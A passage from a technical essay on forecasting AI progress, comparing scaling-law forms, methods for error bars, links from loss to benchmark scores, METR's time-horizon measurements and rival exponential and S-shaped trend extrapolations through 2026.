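With k = 1, this is the additive law. A smaller k makes the benefit of more parameters depend on the amount of data. The additive law had an R² of 0.995 inside the grid of Farseer runs, but its error on the 112 expensive runs mentioned earlier was about four times the new law's. Farseer's error on those runs was 0.80%, against 0.60% for the new law. A pure compute law with an irreducible loss, fitted separately at each ratio of tokens to parameters, had an error of 0.99% overall. Its error was lower than the new law's near the best ratio, at 0.77% against 0.88%.

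Other researchers let the curve change direction. On logarithmic scales, a broken neural scaling law is a chain of nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends. Each bend adds three constants, for its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several predictors at once. Its law extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the Chinchilla runs, its error was 0.004, compared with 0.017 for the additive law. Three simplified versions can approximate any smooth curve just as closely given enough bends, but they usually extrapolated worse, so flexibility alone does not explain the result.

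The broken law did badly in Bryant and Liu's comparison, where it had to combine all predictors into one number. In each of these papers, the law that performs best overall is the one the paper proposes, as Farseer did in *Predictable Scale*. Researchers who design a law may unintentionally adjust it to the test runs or put more effort into fitting it. The results for Farseer show how much fitting can matter. *Predictable Scale* reported an average error of 0.50% on six large models. *Skaling* fitted Farseer to fewer runs from the same grid, tested it on seven large models from the same study, and got an error of 2.43%, even after trying several fitting programs.

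### From one order of magnitude to four

Most of these tests extrapolate only a short distance. According to Bryant and Liu, the seven large Farseer runs used only 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the main grid. *Skaling*'s own far test had three runs at about ten times the compute of its grid, and the error fell from 5.17% with the additive law to 0.70% with the new one. On the seven large Farseer runs, however, the two laws had almost the same error, 2.46% and 2.31%, although the new law had a much lower error in nearer tests on the same data.

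*Skaling* reports constants for the Farseer runs that let us compare the two laws at larger scales. Both laws predict a loss of about 0.81 bits per character for a model with 2 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, which is near the top of the grid. The table shows their predictions as parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion.

| Compute relative to the starting point | Additive law | Law with the power k |
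|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

The gap between the two laws is about 4% after one order of magnitude and 30% after four. It grows mainly because the irreducible loss is 0.45 in the additive law and 0.03 in the other law. *Skaling* does not interpret the lower value as evidence that loss can fall almost to zero. None of the runs went far enough to show whether there is a constant floor or a slowly shrinking penalty.

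The laws differ more in how they allocate compute than in the loss they predict. One order of magnitude beyond the Farseer runs, their optimal ratios of tokens to parameters already differ by a factor of roughly ten.

A law that extrapolates best over one order of magnitude therefore deserves some trust at that distance, but much less at four. Even a success at two orders of magnitude, such as the particle physics forecast by Uslu and colleagues, can't rule out a later bend. Caballero and colleagues studied this limit with a puzzle in which a network must discover which 4 of 40 bits determine the answer. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, but their law still predicted its later improvement. Yet even when they simulated the same curve without noise, the law could extrapolate past a bend only if the bend was close enough to the convex hull of the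 fitted points.

A forecaster who doesn't know the right form of the scaling law can still widen the error bars to reflect that uncertainty. Three methods do this by replacing the assumed form with a weaker assumption.

### Reporting the spread

The simplest way to get error bars is to fit several laws and report the range of their forecasts. A forecaster would keep only laws that describe the data about equally well. On the Chinchilla runs, this would remove the broken law and the one-predictor law with a ceiling, because their errors on the full data were about four times those of the other laws. For the target with 10,000 times the compute, the forecasts of the two laws in the table above range from 0.43 to 0.56.

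The range across the listed laws replaces the assumption that one law is right with the assumption that the true value lies between their forecasts. This assumption is weaker, but the forecaster chose the list, and laws that all describe a smooth decline can all be wrong at once. The range also has no stated probability of containing the true value. It is usually much narrower than the general bound on disagreement because it includes only curves that somebody has thought of.

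A forecaster can sometimes combine the rival laws in one larger formula and treat the choice between them as another constant to estimate. The quadratic was the larger formula for the four pilot runs, and the power k is the added constant in *Skaling*. But an interval from a single data set can again be too narrow. On the full Farseer grid, k was 0.41 and varied by only about 0.01 between repeated fits. Across other data sets, including the original Chinchilla runs, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.90. A developer working with a new kind of data should probably consider that whole range.

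### A prior over curve shapes

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible curves, and update it with the observed runs. Forecasts then average over the curves that remain plausible. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, built such a prior from three families of curves. One falls without a break, one falls with one to three breaks, and one falls, rises and falls again to represent double descent, which researchers have observed in some real networks.

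They drew 1.6 million artificial curves from this prior and trained a transformer to predict the later part of each from the earlier part. Given the first points of a real scaling curve, the network returns a probability distribution for the later ones. On 72 curves from image classification, its average error was 0.028, compared with 0.041 for a single best-fitting broken law.

Lee and colleagues also scored the error bars by log-likelihood, which is high when a forecast gave high probability to what happened and very low when it was confidently wrong. On 16 curves with double descent, the network averaged 2.6. A Bayesian fit that assumed a pure power law averaged −10.6, so it typically gave the actual outcomes about 500,000 times less probability density. That fit allowed for uncertainty in the constants, but no choice of constants lets a power law fall, rise and fall again, as double descent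 curves do.

A wide prior can make predictions less accurate when the true curve is simple. On machine translation curves, the network's error was 0.025, while a Bayesian fit of one suitable form had an error of 0.014. Lee and colleagues suggest that the more complicated shapes in the prior interfered with the network's predictions.

Assumptions about the curve's shape are now in the prior instead of the functional form. An important one is that if the last observed part of a curve is falling, the prior excludes any new break beyond it. Lee and colleagues consider such breaks inherently too hard to predict, and say that including them would lead to excessive uncertainty and poor predictions. This is reasonable for a tool that has to give useful forecasts for typical curves, but it means that the intervals don't account for the bend that a forecaster of much larger AI systems has most reason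 to worry about. In one of their double descent examples, the network was given only a falling segment and failed to predict the rise that followed.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also trains a network to forecast a language model's task accuracy later in training. The network's intervals from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 77.6% of the outcomes, close to the intended 80%. This is good evidence that the intervals are reliable for runs like those in the test, but it doesn't show how reliable they would be for a much larger system.

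### Intervals from held-out errors

Conformal prediction builds an interval from the errors that a method made on data it had not seen. Bryant and Liu prefer it to a bootstrap of the fit, whose spread shrinks as runs accumulate even if the law is systematically wrong. For extrapolation in compute, their procedure is:

1. Sort the runs by compute and fit the law to the lowest 40%.
2. Predict every run above the cut and record the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual loss.
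3. Move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, until it passes 85%.
4. Take the range that leaves out the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of the recorded errors, and apply it to the new forecast.

Suppose the remaining errors run from −0.01 to +0.03, which means the law has tended to predict losses that are too high. A forecast of 2.00 then gets a 90% interval of 1.94 to 2.02, which extends further below the forecast than above it. This corrects for part of the law's past bias, even though the forecaster doesn't know the right form.

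The interval assumes exchangeability rather than a particular form for the scaling law. Exchangeability means that the new error is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the recorded ones. With 99 recorded errors, the new one has a 5% chance of being among the five largest of the 100 and a 5% chance of being among the five smallest. The interval excludes both groups, so its coverage is 90% whatever the true curve looks like.

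Sorting by compute makes exchangeability more plausible than a random split does, because the recorded errors then also come from extrapolations. But it doesn't make a distant target exchangeable with nearby tests. Suppose the four pilot runs bend by c, as before, and have no noise. A developer who fits a line to the first three and predicts the fourth misses by 3.3c. The forecast at 6, from a line fitted to all four, misses by 19c, almost six times as much, so an interval based on the 3.3c error would be far too narrow.

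The recorded errors are also not independent, because the procedure predicts the most expensive runs again after every cut. A hundred recorded errors may therefore contain much less information than a hundred independent ones.

A developer can reduce the first problem by recording errors only from predictions that extrapolate as far as the forecast does, following the earlier advice on holding out the largest runs. But a 90% interval built this way needs at least 19 recorded errors, because a smaller set has no errors extreme enough to mark its ends. Four pilot runs can't provide that many, though a large grid might. Even then, the curve could bend more sharply beyond the data than within it.

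## Predicting benchmark scores and task lengths

A developer with a good forecast of a future AI model's loss still has to convert that loss into a benchmark score to predict whether the model will pass an exam. Forecasters do this with an S-shaped curve, which they fit to AI models whose loss and score they have already measured. The curve's constants include L0, the loss at which the score is halfway between its floor and ceiling, and k, which sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls.

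### How the two errors add up

Suppose a benchmark has four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%, and the ceiling is 100%, k is 10 and L0 is 2.2. A small error in the loss forecast changes the predicted score roughly in proportion to the slope of the link. An error of 0.02, or about 1%, changes the predicted score by 3.8 percentage points at a loss of 2.2, where the curve is steepest, by 1.6 points at 2.0, and by only 0.04 points at 2.8.

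The link's constants are also uncertain. If they add an error of 3 points where the link is steepest, and this error is independent of the 3.8-point error, the variances add and the total error is √(3.8² + 3²), or about 4.8 points.

An AI model with a loss around 2.8 scores about 25% whatever its exact loss, so the tiny error at 2.8 is not evidence that the forecast is good or of where the score will start to rise.

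### Two links that agree on weak AI models

Suppose a second forecaster thinks that scale helps with only half the questions and that AI models will keep guessing on the other half, so the ceiling is 62.5%. This forecaster also uses a k of 10 but puts L0 at about 2.27. The table compares the two links.

| Loss | Score with a ceiling of 100% | Score with a ceiling of 62.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
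| 2.7 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 2.6 | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 2.5 | 28.6% | 28.4% |
| 2.3 | 45.2% | 40.9% |
| 2.0 | 91.1% | 60.1% |

If the developer has measured only the four weakest AI models, no realistic benchmark can distinguish the links. With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score near 28% by 1.4 points, and detecting the gap between the links at a loss of 2.5 would take more than 300,000 questions. But at a loss of 2.0 their forecasts are 31 points apart, far more than any plausible error in the loss forecast would cause. Measuring one more AI model with a loss of 2.3 would help distinguish the links more than measuring many more weak ones.

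Scores near the ceiling have the same weakness. With the first link, AI models with losses of 1.7 and 1.5 would score 99.5% and 99.9%, a difference of four questions in 1,000, which a few mistakes in the answer key would hide.

### How many tasks scale predictably

Real benchmarks often don't follow a smooth curve at all. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others. They counted a task as predictable if its score was close to a straight line once they had transformed the loss, for example with this formula:

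score = a × e^(c × L) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much, had no trend, or fell as loss improved.

This percentage is better read as a warning than as an estimate for benchmarks in general, because all 46 tasks come from one set of experiments. Even if they were a random sample of benchmarks, the 95% interval would run from about 25% to 53%. The criterion also excludes tasks whose scores follow a clean S-shaped curve, because Lourie, Hu and Cho put sudden rises in a separate category as hard to extrapolate. A forecaster with data from the steep part of the curve could probably predict scores on some of those tasks.

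The same task can also look predictable in one study and not in another. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study. Lourie and colleagues evaluated 200 saved versions of AI models from that study, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend was visible in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered a narrower range of losses. The score at a given loss can also change with the training text.

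### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The debate about sudden rises dates to 2022, when Wei and others described "emergent" abilities. On some tasks, AI models scored near chance up to a certain size and much better above it. If abilities arise this way, we can't predict them from the scores of smaller models. In 2023 Schaeffer and others replied that some of these jumps can disappear when performance is measured with a different metric.

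For example, an answer might be ten tokens long and count as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, an AI model that gets each token right 50% of the time gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token, it gets 11% of answers right, and at 95% it gets 60%. Accuracy per token may have improved steadily while the share of correct answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

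Later work supports a position between the two. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and others in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" despite a change of metric. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues conclude that a careful choice of metric removes only some of the irregularity.

A smoother metric, such as accuracy per token, is easier to forecast, but users usually still care about whether the whole answer is correct. Small errors grow when a forecaster converts accuracy per token into accuracy on whole answers. If the forecast accuracy per token is 95% and the true value is 93%, the forecast accuracy on ten-token answers is about 60% and the true value is about 48%.

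### Using other developers' AI models as data

Few researchers can afford to train AI models across the whole steep part of a curve of benchmark score against compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided this cost in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by using about 100 public models from different families, which are series of models that share a training recipe. Some families get far better scores than others from the same compute, so a single curve fits the models badly.

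Their solution was to model scores as depending on a small number of underlying capabilities, which in turn depend on compute. Each model family converts compute into these capabilities with its own efficiency, but the relationship between capabilities and task performance is the same for all families. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the researchers could predict them from weaker models. They could also use the scores of GPT-4 and similar models on simpler benchmarks to predict how well those models would do as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

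This result conflicts less with the 39% than it may seem, because that study counted S-shaped curves as failures. A large public collection probably also covers more of the curve than one developer's pilot runs. But predicting GPT-4's performance as an agent required its scores on other benchmarks. Nobody has those scores for an AI model that doesn't exist yet, so a forecaster must first extrapolate its capabilities. The efficiency of a new model family is also unknown until someone has measured some of its models.

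### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, because scores start near the floor and soon reach the ceiling. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give every AI model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is:

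score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

An AI model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is higher when the questions are closer to each other in difficulty. The formula doesn't include dates or compute. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations. They set the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

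AI models that took several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a single scale. Suppose AI model P scores 88% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so its capability is 2. P also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, where a newer AI model, Q, scores 73%. If the hard benchmark also has a slope of 1, its difficulty is 3 and Q's capability is 4, two units above P. If its slope is 2, its difficulty is 2.5 and Q's capability is 3, only one unit above P. Both slopes fit all three scores, so measuring the gap between P and Q requires more AI models that have taken both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues dropped AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks for this kind of reason.

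The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale because most AI models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates their difficulty. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, which is the part that matters most for forecasts.

The method also assumes that one number can describe an AI model's capability. Ho and colleagues state that this is false and that they assumed it for simplicity. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, it predicted too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. An accurate forecast of the index can therefore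 still lead to a wrong forecast for a particular skill.

To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues also related it to METR's time horizons:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this formula predicts 181 minutes, while METR measured 137. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. But because the formula is exponential, a capability estimate that is 0.1 too high raises the predicted time horizon by 45%.

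### How METR computes a time horizon

The time horizon itself comes from another S-shaped curve, with the length of a task in place of loss. METR computes it in three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the average taken on a logarithmic scale). If there are no usable times, an expert or a researcher estimates the length.
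2. An AI system attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve has two constants for each AI system:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

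A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects time horizons in other kinds of work to differ widely.

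In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It recalculated the time horizons of 14 AI systems, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This is good evidence that the intervals accounted for the effect of choosing different tasks of a similar kind.

### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the task set

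A month later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the end of the enlarged set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for the model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

The published time horizons for Opus 4.6, 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, imply a β of roughly 0.59. The fitted curve then looks like this:

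| Length of task for a human | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The curve is so shallow that a small error in the success rate moves the crossing point a long way. If the true success rate at 12 hours were 60%, the same slope would put the time horizon at nearly 24 hours. By Cotra's count, the set has only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

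No task in the data takes more than 30 hours, so the interval's upper end of 66 hours is an extrapolation to tasks more than twice that long. The interval extends a factor of 5.5 above the estimate but only a factor of 2.3 below it, because the data include many shorter tasks that can rule out a low value and almost none long enough to rule out a high one.

At the edge of the data, the estimated time horizon depends on the functional form of the fitted curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was better than the model's actual performance, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve had flattened to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could fall more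 steeply.

METR (2026) explained in a January note on the method's limits that better performance on long tasks can lower the 80% time horizon, because the curve's two constants can't fit both ends separately.

METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates, including curves with thicker tails and methods that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives gave 50% time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% time horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. The choice of method had less effect on the estimates for most other AI systems, whose time horizons lay further inside the data. When METR held out groups of similar tasks and predicted the results on them, a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system did best, but several other methods did nearly as well.

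The choice of tasks made a larger difference. Excluding tasks whose text or solutions are public lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR attributes the drop mainly to Opus 4.6's high scores on a handful of machine learning problems, so a few tasks can apparently change the estimate by hours.

Another functional form is exponential decay, in which each additional hour of work multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared it with METR's logistic curve on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two gave similar rankings of AI models and time horizons of the same order of magnitude, but their predicted success rates can differ greatly on tasks longer than the time horizon. On a task four times as long as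 the 50% time horizon, exponential decay implies a success rate of 6%, while the logistic curve for Opus 4.6 gives 31%.

### Difficulty does not rise evenly with length

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. They used the same spline for all 26 systems.

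The fitted difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and close to a straight line elsewhere. An AI system whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes therefore improves much less than one whose time horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

A flat stretch also makes time horizons imprecise. If difficulty rises only a fifth as fast there as elsewhere, an error in an AI system's estimated ability that would shift its time horizon by 20% on the steeper part would shift it by a factor of 1.2^5, or about 2.5, on the flat part. GPT-4's time horizon of around four minutes falls within this stretch.

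Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held out a fifth of the data to test their approach. It predicted success better overall than the logistic curve with a shared slope, which had beaten METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures. METR had tried splines before without any gain, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI system. The new analysis isn't evidence against the exponential growth in time horizons, because the fit doesn't use release dates.

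Extrapolation to longer tasks is harder to justify if doubling a task's length adds little difficulty at five minutes but much more at two hours. A forecaster then can't simply assume how much difficulty a doubling adds between 30 hours and a month.

### Errors in the human times

Every time horizon also depends on how well METR knows the length of its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time and rely on an expert's estimate. The share is much higher for long tasks, as METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

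In its March note, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high by chance, so these errors tend to inflate the time horizons of the strongest AI systems.

METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the time horizon changed, and extending the trend back to zero noise. The correction lowered the standard estimate for Opus 4.6 by roughly 25 to 40%. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain because it is itself an extrapolation. A simpler check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, reduced recent time horizons by only 10 to 15%.

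In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

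The doubling time is more robust because it depends on ratios. If all human times are too high by a factor of 2.3, all time horizons are too high by the same factor, and the number of doublings between two AI systems stays the same. A forecast of when AI systems will reach a particular time horizon is less robust, because its starting point can be wrong by more than one doubling.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but lacked the data to test this. Suppose measured time horizons rise from 1 minute to 16 hours, about ten doublings. If an ordinary professional would take twice as long as METR's experts on the longest tasks but the same time on the shortest, the true rise is about eleven doublings, and the doubling time is 9% shorter.

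### Longer tasks

METR has since extended the range of its data. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a new set of tasks, which adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon of 12 or 20 hours therefore no longer has to lie at the end of the data. But timing several people on a longer task costs more, so the lengths of very long tasks are likely to remain rough estimates.

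When METR gave AI models the open-ended task of designing new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments, another open-ended task. A time horizon based on tasks that a program can score is therefore a poor guide to work that requires this kind of judgment, even if the work takes a human just as long.

Length may also become a worse measure of difficulty as tasks get longer. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. Cotra argues that many projects lasting months or years can also be partly divided this way. A team can split up a month of programming more easily than an hour of debugging. If projects could be divided perfectly, AI systems that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects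 of any size.

Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into short tasks will work perfectly, because people work better when they understand the whole project, and dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. Still, if difficulty levels off even partly for tasks longer than a few weeks, a modest gain in ability could extend an AI system's time horizon from weeks to years. A curve fitted to tasks of up to 30 hours provides no evidence about whether this will happen.

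## Extending capability trends into the future

When release date is the only predictor, every future date lies beyond the data, so the forecast depends heavily on choices forecasters make. They decide how many past years to include, which curve to fit to them, and, often without noticing, which vertical scale to use.

METR's trend is the usual starting point. In a paper first titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon. The line gave a doubling time of about seven months, and they expected AI systems to complete month-long tasks around mid-2029. It accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms, but time horizons grew more than 3,000-fold between GPT-2 and o3, so the remaining 2% still leaves a typical system about 40% off the line.

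### How far back to look

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the first year of data included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates for three windows, using both the original and enlarged task sets. The last column shows what each newer estimate implies for the next two years.

| Systems included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged tasks | Growth in two years |
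|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196.5 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 300-fold |

The enlarged task set changed the recent trend because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The first row barely changed, partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old values.

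METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days for the long-run trend on the original tasks and 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 on the enlarged task set. The intervals don't overlap because each is calculated assuming a steady pace within its own period. By comparison, ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

A later estimate also puts growth above the long-run rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months and that recent AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Over two years, time horizons would grow about 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time and about 100-fold with a 3.6-month doubling time.

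A trend that starts at 40 hours in November 2026 reaches tasks of one working month after about two doublings, which is early 2028 at the slower pace and July 2027 at the faster one. It reaches tasks of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in March 2030 at the slower pace and summer 2028 at the faster one.

A short window can reveal a change of pace sooner, but it contains few systems, and forecasters tend to choose its starting point after looking at the data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. METR's estimate for 2024 onward on the original tasks is shorter than either, at 109 days, though it also covers systems released after August. One or two new systems can evidently change a short-window estimate a great deal.

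### An S-shaped curve that had already bent

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 frontier systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their time horizons:

h = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ1 × date + δ2)))

Here γ is the ceiling, and δ1 and δ2 set the steepness and timing of the rise. The curve gains the most minutes per day at its inflection point, where h is half the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' fit put this point at 6 June 2025, five months before the last system in their data. A curve with the same inflection date and a ceiling of roughly 210 minutes fits METR's published time horizons about as well as theirs.

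They also propose an explanation for why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their second statistical model, an AI system's time horizon is a product of two components:

h = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

The base component covers what an AI model can do without extended reasoning. The reasoning component covers training to work through a problem in writing before answering. This training began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, so the component is zero for earlier systems. Each component follows its own S-shaped curve against release date. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

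Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version, a product of several S-shaped curves with evenly spaced inflection points. If two components each start out growing at a rate r, their product grows at 2r at first, at r after the first component levels off, and not at all after the second does. A series of technologies that each level off can therefore produce a long rise, which continues only if new ones arrive. On this view, METR's extrapolation assumes that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep coming.

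That seems a reasonable account of what could sustain a trend. But in the simplified version the growth rate can only fall, as it does in a single S-shaped curve, where the doubling time at the inflection point is already twice its early value. METR's doubling times instead got shorter after 2023. The fitted product can allow for this because its reasoning factor stays at 1 until reasoning models appear and then starts to rise.

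### Squared errors in minutes

The S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, which is a typical error of about 5 minutes. The mean squared error was 340 for METR's exponential (about 18 minutes) and 204 for the product of base and reasoning (about 14 minutes).

Squaring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest systems. A curve that puts GPT-2's time horizon at 20 seconds, when METR measured 2, is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 0.09 to the total squared error. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which has a time horizon of 173 minutes, adds about 300. The curve with a ceiling of 210 minutes puts GPT-2's time horizon at around a ten-thousandth of a second, which hardly affects the curve's score.

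METR's error bars have been about a factor of two in each direction, for short time horizons as well as long ones. Logarithms suit such errors better than minutes do, because a miss by a factor of two then counts the same for any system. Minutes would be the right unit if every measurement were uncertain by about the same number of minutes.

Even if the exponential's entire squared error came from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the curve would miss that system by 71 minutes. METR's interval for the system runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so a forecaster couldn't reject either curve based on a miss that size.

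The comparison favors the S-shaped curve in two further ways. The S-shaped curve has three adjustable constants while the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues scored both on the data used to fit them. They also scored the exponential in minutes, although METR had fitted it to logarithms. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair and say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Their analysis supports that more modest claim but gives little support to the date of 6 June 2025.

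### What happened in 2026

Newer systems have since provided a test of these curves. The table gives the time horizon each curve implied for November 2026. The three exponentials start from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes when Anthropic released it in November 2025.

| Curve | Implied time horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| S-shaped curve | at most 3.5 hours |
| Base times reasoning | under 10 hours |
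| Exponential, doubling every 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days | 37 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 89 days | 93 hours |

The figure for base multiplied by reasoning is approximate. METR's 2025 trend line was at about four hours in mid-2026, when the two forecasts still agreed. A component can at most double after its inflection point.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out days after the last system in Ge and colleagues' data and was already above the 210-minute ceiling, though its interval of 170 to 729 minutes included the ceiling. Three months later, the whole interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) was above it. If the strongest systems now complete tasks of about 40 hours, the S-shaped curve is too low by a factor of more than ten, the product by a factor of at least four, and the long-run exponential by a factor of two. The line fitted to systems since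 2023 comes closest to that length.

The November figure comes from a new set of tasks. That change could partly explain a twofold difference, but it seems unlikely to explain a tenfold one.

These results rule out a plateau at a few hours, but they are much weaker evidence against a higher one. On an S-shaped curve, the growth rate at a time horizon h is the early rate multiplied by 1 − h/ceiling. When h reaches a fifth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 20%, which is roughly the uncertainty in METR's doubling time since 2023. With time horizons at 40 hours, a ceiling of 200 hours, little more than a month of work, would therefore be hard to detect. The results also don't refute Ge and colleagues' argument about breakthroughs, since a forecaster can always add a third component to explain the growth in 2026. For the same reason, the product can't be used to date a plateau until someone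 can say which components are still to come.

### Curves that reach infinity

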